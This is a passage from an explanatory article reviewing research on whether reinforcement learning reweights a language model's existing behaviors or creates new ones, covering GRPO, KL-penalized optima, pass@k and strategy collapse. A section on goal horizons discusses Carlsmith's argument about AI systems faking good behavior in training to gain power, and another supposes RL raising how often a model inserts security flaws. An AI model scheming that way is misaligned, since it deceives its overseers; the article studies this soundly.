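# Whether reinforcement learning reweights a language model's existing behaviors or creates new ones

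## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and what counts as a new behavior

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. They then train it further to answer questions, write working code or carry out long tasks. For this later training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, some process scores them, and training raises the probability of outputs like the ones that scored well.

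Researchers disagree about whether RL only makes a model do more often what it could already do, or also teaches it skills it didn't learn in pretraining. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews work on both sides and argues that RL does teach new skills.

If RL only reweights existing behavior, then the pretraining data largely determines what a finished model can do and how it is inclined to act, and a developer could learn most of this by examining the model before RL begins. That examination would miss any behavior that RL creates. The answer also affects how to allocate computing power. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that extra computing power should go to pretraining if RL mostly sharpens existing behavior, and to RL if it can discover new behavior.

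Some developers commonly hold that later training mainly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic write that it is very poorly understood whether this is true, and they cite evidence on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which supports the view. But Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

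### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. Models are usually pretrained on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026).

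The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given Lambert's example prompt, "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Predicting text well takes more than memorizing phrases. Marks and colleagues observe that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires some grasp of long multiplication, and continuing a forum thread requires a model of the people in it, including their goals and temperaments. So a model acquires both abilities and inclinations during pretraining.

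Pretraining data can include large amounts of model-written text as well as human writing. The corpus for the open-source model family in *K2-Horizon* (2026) included about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Many developers also add a "midtraining" stage before RL. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs for hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly software-engineering material, with a small share of recorded agent sessions. A behavior that looks like a product of RL may therefore have been learned earlier, from text that another model wrote.

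Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers collect demonstrations of good answers and train the model to predict them, with the same kind of objective as before. RL needs no demonstrations, only a way to score what the model produces. In one long-standing form of RL, the score comes from a second model trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes its unit tests. According to Lambert, the 2024 Tülu 3 project named RLVR and DeepSeek R1 made it popular.

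In each RLVR step, the training program picks a prompt, such as a math problem with a known answer, and the model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, perhaps eight of them. The rollouts differ because the program draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A checker then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose two of the eight are correct, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, subtracts this average from each reward, which gives 0.75 for the correct rollouts and -0.25 for the wrong ones. The standard version also divides these differences by the spread of the group's rewards. The update then changes the parameters to make the tokens in the correct rollouts more probable after that prompt and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight rollouts are wrong, every reward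 equals the average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and the update changes this distribution. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which training computes one reward. For a math problem, that is a single answer, but it can be longer. Shen and colleagues reproduced the whole training pipeline at small scale in chess, with models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They pretrained on human games, fine-tuned on synthetic lines of play and ran GRPO on puzzles. In these puzzles, an episode is a series of moves with the opponent's replies in between. It ends if the model makes a wrong move, and the reward is 1 only if every move is right.

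### Counting attempts

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model can do, since a model that fails on the first try may succeed on the tenth. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers passes the check. Pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. Pass@k rises quickly with k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries and a 92% chance in 256.

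Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made pass@k the main measure in this debate when they found, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that base models outscore their RL-trained versions once k is large. However, a model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and a larger k gives it more chances to do so. Yue and colleagues therefore read some of the successful solutions by hand. Code that must pass unit tests is much harder to get right by luck.

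### What "new" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "new", which has at least three meanings in this literature.

In the strict sense, a behavior is new if it lies outside the starting model's *support*, the set of outputs to which the model gives nonzero probability. Almost no behavior meets this definition, because the last operation in a language model, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities and in principle never returns exactly zero. Every string of tokens therefore has some chance of appearing. Even drawing tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given 200-token answer about once in 10^1000 attempts. Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that strict support is too weak a notion for judging capability. A network with random parameters also gives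 every string some probability, so by this test even pretraining creates no new behaviors.

Whether an answer is impossible for a model or only rare also depends on the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues used a top-p value of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens at each position, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and discards the rest. An answer that requires a discarded token can't appear in their samples, though it could occasionally appear if no tokens were discarded.

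A more useful test is whether the starting model produces the behavior within a stated number of samples. Li and Liu use "accessible support" to mean what a model can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They picture it as a landscape in which behaviors in basins appear routinely under ordinary sampling, behaviors in tails appear only over many samples, and behaviors behind barriers require a series of individually improbable steps. *Reweighting*, which Li and Liu call "elicitation", means raising the frequency of behavior in a basin or a tail. *Creation* means making available behavior that the starting model did not produce within the budget.

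Whether a solution counts as new therefore depends on k, the number of times the original model is sampled. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right after it. The "before" score came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. When sampled at random, the model before RL was right 23.5% of the time on these problems and solved each of them within 64 tries. RL therefore produced 29 new solutions if the original model is judged by one greedy answer, but none if it is judged by 64 samples. There is no natural choice of k, and a large k can hide real differences. A solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000 may both count as old, but RL will find the more common one far more easily.

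"New" can also mean a new combination of old parts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives an example that separates all three meanings. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Qu fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on each operation separately and never on a mixture. The model then performed each operation perfectly. On 150 held-out problems that mixed the two, none of its 64 samples per problem was correct. After 150 GRPO updates, its accuracy on those problems averaged about 48%.

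By the stated budget, this counts as creation on the held-out problems, although the new behavior combines skills the model already had. But Qu found in the training logs that before RL the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 *training* prompts at least once in 64 samples. The model therefore already occasionally produced correct mixtures on those prompts, which gave RL something to amplify, so in the strict sense nothing was new. Two Qwen models that were also perfect on the separate operations and solved none of the held-out mixtures were still at zero after the same RL. Anyone claiming that RL created a skill therefore needs to specify the prompts as well as the number of samples.

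### Abilities and dispositions

All of these examples concern abilities, meaning what a model can do. A disposition, or propensity, is what a model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and provides test items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to the need for power. A model can have all the ability a task requires and still fail because of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but fails at fair allocation because it favors one gender or age group.

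They also measure ability and propensity differently. In their model, more ability never makes a system do worse, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a system can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15, but a system that is too cautious takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500.

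Even if RL only reweights existing behaviors, it can change a model's dispositions, because a disposition is a matter of how often the model does something. Suppose a base model inserts a security flaw in one program out of a thousand, and RL raises that to one in two. A pass@k test with a large k would show no new ability, but users would find the model very different. A finding that RL creates nothing new as measured by pass@k therefore doesn't show that it leaves dispositions as they were after pretraining.

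Pretraining gives a model behavioral tendencies before any later training begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on data that differed only in its content about AI systems. It defines an "alignment prior" as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviors a base model draws on when prompted to play a given character. Marks and colleagues likewise describe later training as selecting and refining one character, the assistant, from the many a base model can simulate. They add that the case for this view may weaken as developers scale up the later training.

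### How far ahead a goal reaches

The question is especially sharp for a model's *goal horizon*, which is how far in the future its goals lie. A goal here is an outcome that explains a pattern in the model's choices, and using the word does not imply inner experience. Romero and colleagues include a closely related disposition in their battery, temporal discounting, which is how quickly a reward loses value as its delay increases.

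A long goal horizon is easy to confuse with a long planning horizon. An agent that spends a month on a software project may plan weeks ahead and accept slow early progress for a better result. If training scores the project at the end of the month, everything the agent is working toward can still fall inside the episode. By contrast, a chatbot whose episodes last a minute could, in principle, have a goal that extends beyond the episode, such as choosing its words for their effect next year.

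The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training to gain power. Its section *Two concepts of an "episode"* defines an episode as the span of time over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, that span cannot exceed six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens later. It may be much shorter, and it may differ from the unit that developers call an episode. In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. Whether training pushes it toward generosity depends on the algorithm, not on whether developers call each day an episode.

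Training on longer episodes does not by itself give a model goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith argues that training on month-long tasks puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion, and that it penalizes any long-range goal that reduces the model's reward within the month, unless the model pursues that reward as a means to its long-range goal. Carlsmith still suspects that such training makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since it gives a model practice in reasoning about distant consequences, but describes part of this intuition as very hazy. Developers might also train for such goals deliberately, for instance by rewarding a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise a company's profit years from now.

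The hard case is a goal that doesn't reduce the model's reward during training. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn to maximize coins over those ten minutes or over all time. If both goals lead to the same behavior for ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favor one over the other. Something else must determine which goal the model learns, possibly the relative simplicity of the two goals or the model's *horizon prior*, which is how likely pretraining has made short goal horizons relative to long ones.

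## What the training rule can and cannot do to a model's probabilities

If two outputs earn the same reward, the optimum of a common RL objective keeps their relative frequency exactly as it was before training. The simple formula for this optimum is the strongest theoretical support for the view that RL only reweights what a model already does. Real training departs from the formula. Some departures make a model stop finding solutions it used to find, and others can help it reach solutions that would be too unlikely to find in practice under the formula.

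### The ideal solution

Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each output, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages these logarithms according to how often the new policy produces each output. The result is zero if the policies match, and it grows as the new policy favors outputs that the old one rarely produced. Training then tries to maximize

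average reward − β × KL divergence

where the number β sets the price of moving away.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Take the old probability of each output y, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities again sum to one:

target(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

The objective can be rewritten as β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this target. Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when the policy equals the target.

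With RLVR's rewards of 1 and 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves the wrong answers alone, and rescales. If the starting model succeeds on a prompt with probability s, the new success rate is

s × exp(1/β) / (1 − s + s × exp(1/β))

With β = 0.2, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. A success rate of 1% rises to about 60%, because the correct answers now have a weight of 1.48 against 0.99 for the wrong ones. A rate of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

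This is literally reweighting, and it doesn't require training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the same ideal solution by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the starting model and assigning them new weights.

The formula is less restrictive than the example suggests, because the multiplier depends on β. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million, which raises a success rate of one in a million to 99.8%. The formula cannot raise a probability of exactly zero, but a softmax never produces one, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. So the ideal solution to a weakly penalized objective could make almost any behavior the usual one. If RL fails to do this in practice, the reason must be how training searches for that solution.

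GRPO changes the model's probabilities more than the plain formula does because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that in an idealized version of the algorithm, the best policy at each round is still a reweighted copy of the starting model, but the exponent is 1/β divided by the standard deviation of the previous round's rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, that deviation is at most 0.5, so the exponent at least doubles, apart from the effect of a small constant that keeps the division stable. Mroueh also proves that the success rate settles above the starting model's, provided the starting rate is above zero.

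Neither version of the ideal solution lowers the success rate s on any prompt. Pass@k for a single prompt is 1 − (1 − s)^k, so it can't fall at any k either. Yet Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions at large k. The ideal solution can't produce that result, so the narrowing must have another cause.

### How correct answers crowd one another out

A missing or very weak KL penalty can lead to narrowing. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty as too conservative for long reasoning. Without it, the objective is the average reward, and every policy that always answers correctly scores 1. A policy that always gives the same correct answer scores the same as one that keeps the starting model's full variety of correct answers, so the objective neither favors nor prevents narrowing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves the same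 result and counts concentration on a single answer among the optimal solutions.

What breaks the tie is the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a stripped-down learner that picks one of several outcomes and adjusts a separate score for each. They track the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, i and j. Under exact gradient ascent on the average reward, it changes at the rate

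p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward. Suppose one correct answer has a probability of 20%, another has 10%, and a single wrong answer has the remaining 70%. Both correct answers have the same advantage, 0.7, but the more common one has twice the probability and so gets twice the push. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 10%, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 2:1 to about 5:1. The KL-penalized ideal would have kept it at 2:1.

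Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable under this objective, but it slows greatly when correct answers earn equal rewards. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of every correct answer approaches zero, so training does little to push the correct answers' probabilities further apart. A KL penalty also pulls the ratio of those probabilities back toward its starting value. A real training run may therefore stop well short of full collapse.

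Sampling adds to the imbalance because RLVR learns only from answers that the current model produces. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that common correct answers therefore receive most of the positive updates. If one correct method has a probability of 20% and another 0.1%, a group of eight rollouts includes the common method 83% of the time and the rare one 0.8% of the time. When training reinforces only the common method, the rare one tends to lose probability, since the total must remain one.

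*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every output some probability, the optimal model under a KL penalty does too. The paper concludes that the model can't collapse onto a few outputs. However, the proof doesn't rule out collapse in practice, because a probability can be above zero and still be far too small to matter in any realistic number of samples.

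The guarantee also assumes that the model can represent the ideal solution. Dymetman gives an example where it can't, using three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match are rewarded. The starting model produces a rewarded sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't directly match the first. At β = 0.2, the ideal solution would give about 99% of the probability to the nine rewarded sequences, in the same proportions as in the starting model. The trained model instead put 97% on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them.

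In this example, a *weaker* penalty made the model match the ideal distribution less closely, because the ideal had a success rate that the restricted model could reach only by producing less varied outputs. Language models condition on much more than one previous token, so the example exaggerates how limited they are. Dymetman presents collapse in real models as a qualitative prediction and does not claim to have proved it.

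### How training on one prompt affects another

Losing variety among correct answers does not by itself lower pass@k. A model that always gives the same correct answer to a prompt scores 100% on it at every k. Pass@k falls only if training reduces the success rate on some prompt, most likely through updates made for other prompts.

The ideal solution treats each prompt separately, as though a model could change its answers to one question without touching its answers to any other. A network uses one set of parameters for all of them. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give an approximate formula for the side effect. Suppose that training updates the model on answer y to prompt x. For a small update, the log-probability of answer y' to prompt x' changes by about

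learning rate × K × advantage of y

where K measures how closely the two answers depend on the parameters in the same way. More exactly, K is the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. If K is positive, reinforcing y also reinforces y'. If it is negative, reinforcing y suppresses y', even when y' is correct.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 math problems and found that the log-probability of correct solutions the base model had written earlier fell during training. Under the ideal solution every correct answer gains probability, so this decline is a direct sign that training departed from that solution. Average accuracy rose over the same period, but pass@256, averaged over four math benchmarks, dropped below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger losses of probability on correct solutions went with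 larger drops in pass@128. The correlation supports their explanation but doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a general loss of variety.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found a similar effect on the training problems themselves. It compared the number of problems an RL run had solved at least once so far with the number solved by drawing equally many samples from the unchanged base model. The RL run was ahead at first because it quickly learned the easier problems, but it ended up having solved fewer.

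Song and colleagues found that the trained model tried fewer distinct answers than the base model on problems it had *never* solved. Those problems had no correct rollouts and so supplied no reward gradient. If prompts did not affect one another, the model should have kept answering them as the base model does. Instead, it became more repetitive both on the problems it could solve and on the unsolved ones, where it still needed variety. This is stronger evidence for spillover than a test-set comparison, because the model had no successes on the unsolved problems from which it could have learned to repeat itself.

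### Strategy collapse

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, combine competition and spillover in one theory. They use the same gradient dot product, K, to group a model's answers into strategies, which are sets of answers that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. To check whether these strategies match what a person would call a method, they had another language model sort correct solutions to math problems by approach. Pairs of solutions that used the same approach had much more positive values of K than pairs that used different approaches.

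They then derive an equation for a strategy's share, meaning its total probability on a given prompt. Leaving out random noise, it is

change in share = learning rate × current share × fitness

This resembles the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which a type spreads if it does better than the population average. Here the average fitness over all strategies for a prompt is zero, so a strategy's share grows if its fitness is positive and shrinks if it is negative. The growth is also proportional to the strategy's current share, so strategies that are both common and fit gain the most.

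Spillover enters through the fitness term, which adds up the effects of updates on *all* the training prompts, each weighted by K. A strategy can therefore become less likely on a prompt even though it is correct there. Suppose a geometry problem has a neat solution by symmetry, but brute calculation earns reward on most other problems in the training set. Updates on those problems make calculation more likely on the geometry problem too, and the symmetry argument becomes less likely even though it works. If calculation often fails on the geometry problem, the success rate there falls. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that favors broadly useful strategies over correct but specialized ones.

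The paper's main theorem is that if accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 100%, GRPO and two related algorithms will, with high probability, put nearly all of a prompt's probability on one strategy. This happens early in a training window whose length is about one divided by the learning rate. The proof requires a small learning rate and long answers, both common in practice. It also treats the values of K as constant while the strategies compete, and assumes that competing strategies are never exactly equal in fitness. Given these simplifications, the result is best read as a description of the pressure on a model during training.

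Another of their theorems shows that a fixed KL penalty cannot always prevent the concentration. The ideal solution keeps correct answers in their old proportions because every correct answer receives a reward of exactly 1. In the strategy theory, a strategy's effective reward also includes what it gains or loses through other prompts, so two correct strategies can have unequal rewards. With β = 0.2, a gap of 0.5 between them would multiply the ratio of their shares by about 12, and a larger gap would give the strategy with the higher reward almost all of the probability.

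In experiments by Huang and colleagues, accuracy often rose and then dropped abruptly late in training. This happened in both model families they tested and under five training recipes, including two with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They argue that a model needs a minimum variety of strategies to stay accurate, so concentrating probability on fewer strategies eventually lowers accuracy. They make an exception for GPQA, a science test with four options per question, because their argument requires many possible answers.

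They also tried to prevent the collapse. For each training problem, another model suggested four methods, and an added term in the objective kept any one method from becoming more likely than the others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipes. GRPO with the suggested methods but without the balancing term also scored 43.3%. The balancing term therefore seems to matter, but the AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about four problems.

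### Answers too rare to reward

The ideal solution raises every nonzero success rate, however small, but a training run can reinforce only the correct answers it samples. In GRPO, a group in which every rollout is wrong provides no learning signal. The table compares the formula's effect at β = 0.2 with the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct answer.

| Starting success rate | Ideal success rate at β = 0.2 | Groups of eight with a correct answer |
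|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 57% |
| 1% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 0.8% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 0.0008% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, the model would need about 125 groups on average to get one that includes a success. If training visits the prompt 15 times, it has an 89% chance of never sampling a correct answer. At a success rate of one in a million, the average wait is about 125,000 groups. At such low rates, training usually has no correct answer to reinforce, even though the formula's own limit does not yet matter.

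GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. In Mroueh's formula, a correct answer has a weight of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the group's success rate. One success in a group of eight therefore gets a weight of about 2.65, while each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. On a prompt where the model already succeeds half the time, the weights are 1 and −1. A few lucky rollouts can therefore start a rapid rise in the success rate, and whether the model improves on a prompt may depend partly on chance in the early steps.

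Xu and colleagues accordingly distinguish three ranges of starting success rate. When the rate is near zero, RLVR has little to reinforce. When it is near one, there is little left to learn, and further reinforcement mostly reduces variety. RLVR is useful between these extremes. *SAGE* (2026) attributes the neglect of rare correct answers to the KL-penalized rule itself, since the rule multiplies their probability under the starting model. However, the rule multiplies the probabilities of rare and common correct answers by the same factor. The rare ones stay rare because they started with much lower probabilities, and sampling then widens the gap.

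### How small gains multiply

The argument so far doesn't show that RL is limited to tasks the base model sometimes solves. It gives each whole answer a single probability, but a long task has many steps, and small gains at each step multiply.

Reweighting the individual steps of a long task can create a new behavior under the budget-based definition. In a task of 100 steps, where each step succeeds independently and any mistake causes the whole task to fail, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 0.003% of the time. Even with 256 attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of completing the task once. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the task about 37% of the time.

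RL on the full task would hardly ever get started, because at a success rate of 0.003%, only about one in 5,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Even the ideal solution with β = 0.2 would raise the success rate only to about 0.4%. A 10-step task with the same kind of steps succeeds 35% of the time, so nearly every group contains a success, and the ideal solution at the same β raises the rate to almost 99%. If the model then performed each step just as reliably in the longer task, it would complete all 100 steps about 88% of the time.

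The same formula with the same penalty therefore gives 0.4% or 88%, depending on which tasks the developer trains on. The 88% figure assumes that the skill carries over completely. Real steps differ in difficulty, errors tend to cluster, and a model may lose track of a long task in ways that don't show up on short ones. On the other hand, the calculation ignores that a model can often notice and correct its mistakes on real tasks.

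Updates carry over from one prompt to another through the model's shared parameters, which also cause the losses Nguyen and colleagues measured. When K is positive, an update on a prompt that the model sometimes solves can raise its success rate on a prompt it has never solved, even one outside the training set. This is consistent with Qu's string-editing experiment, in which a few early successes on training prompts were enough for RL to improve performance on held-out prompts. The ideal solution does not cover held-out prompts, because it applies only where there is a reward.

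The equations do not determine whether gains or losses of this kind will be larger in a particular model. That depends on how often the starting model succeeds on the training problems, and on whether K is mostly positive or negative between those problems and the ones that matter later. K changes during training, and calculating it directly for a large model takes an enormous amount of compute. Researchers have therefore mostly studied its effects by sampling models before and after RL and comparing which problems they can solve.

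## Base and trained models compared by repeated sampling

Much of the evidence that RL only reweights existing behavior comes from sampling models many times before and after training. In most of these comparisons, the trained model does far better on the first attempt, but the starting model solves more problems when both get tens or hundreds of attempts. Critics question whether this reversal reflects what the models can do or only how pass@k counts successes, since it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct.

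### Estimating pass@k

Drawing exactly k answers per problem and checking whether any of them is right gives a result that depends heavily on luck. Researchers therefore usually draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers picked at random from the n would all be wrong. Suppose a model answers a problem 10 times and is right twice. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten answers, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A simpler method would treat the observed 20% as the true success rate and calculate 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, but on average that method gives too low a figure. A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its problems.

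The extra samples help only when n is well above k. When n equals k, each problem scores 1 or 0 depending on whether a single batch contained a correct answer. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so their curves are noisiest at the largest k, where the base models do best.

Two models' curves can cross when training helps on some problems and hurts on others. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while its trained version has an 80% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. At k = 1, the base model scores 5% and the trained model 56%. The trained model soon levels off at about 70% because it never solves the other three problems. The base model passes it at k = 24 and scores over 99% at k = 128.

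The gap can close again if the trained model's chance of solving each of those three problems is tiny rather than zero. At 0.1% per attempt, it would score about 74% at k = 128 and over 99% at k = 4,096. A trained model that seems to have lost the ability to solve a problem may therefore only need many more attempts.

### The original comparison

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and RL versions that other groups had trained. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. For programming and visual tasks, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. Each model answered every problem up to 1,024 times. The models before and after RL received the same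 prompt, without worked examples, and used a sampling temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens.

The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them on all six math benchmarks as k grew. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level math and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two RL-trained models with especially strong AIME24 results, scored as much as 30 points above their base models at small k but fell behind them at large k. The programming and visual tests showed the same pattern.

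To follow the change over time, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| GRPO step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
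| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% at step 150 to 42.5% at step 450, while pass@256 kept falling. On the test problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems.

Five other RL algorithms gave similar results. For all six, pass@1 on the test problems was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that RL leaves much of the base model's potential unused. One exception to the main finding was the model trained with Reinforce++, which scored about half a point above the base model at k = 256 on all three problem sets and nearly tripled the base model's first-attempt accuracy on the olympiad problems. The amount of narrowing therefore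 seems to depend on the length of training and possibly on the algorithm.

Other changes to the training recipe had mixed effects. Using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 improved the trained model at large k, but the base model still overtook it. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because such a penalty should preserve variety.

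Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

They then tested whether the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, in the same range as the answers the base model tends to write. However, this test covered only two AIME24 problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. In a 1,000-token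 solution, one token with a probability of one in 1,000 under the base model raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, yet the base model would take that step only about once in 1,000 attempts.

### Solutions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues recorded which problems each model solved at least once before RL and which it solved at least once after, because an average score doesn't show whether these are the same problems. For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 answers per math problem and 1,024 or 2,048 per problem on other tasks, such as programming and science questions. For OLMo 2, they drew 256.

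| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model that very rarely solves a problem may solve it in one batch of samples and not in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. The difference for ProRL, a model with an unusually long RL run, is much too large to be chance. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo 2 are small enough to be chance.

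The counts of lost and gained problems also depend on how many problems the starting model could already solve. Before RL, the 7B model behind AceReason solved 2,771 problems and failed on 633. After RL, it could no longer solve 2% of the first group but could solve 4% of the second. Losses outnumbered gains only because the first group was more than four times as large. For ProRL, the rates were about 7% lost and 6% gained. Harder test problems might shift the balance toward gains. Four of the six starting models had also already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek R1, which may have left less for RL to add.

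Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier version of ProRL on families of automatically generated puzzles, with three kinds of result:

- On a hard graph-coloring task, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. This is what reweighting would produce.
- On a task called boxnet, the trained model was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, with 49% against 35%.
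- On a leg-counting task, the trained model led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024.

Many of the starting model's puzzle answers were in the wrong format, and Wu and colleagues corrected for this before counting. They suggest the remaining gains may come from following the format more reliably or from combining skills that each worked only some of the time.

### Lucky guesses

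A large k makes lucky guesses in mathematics more likely, as *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) also warns. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

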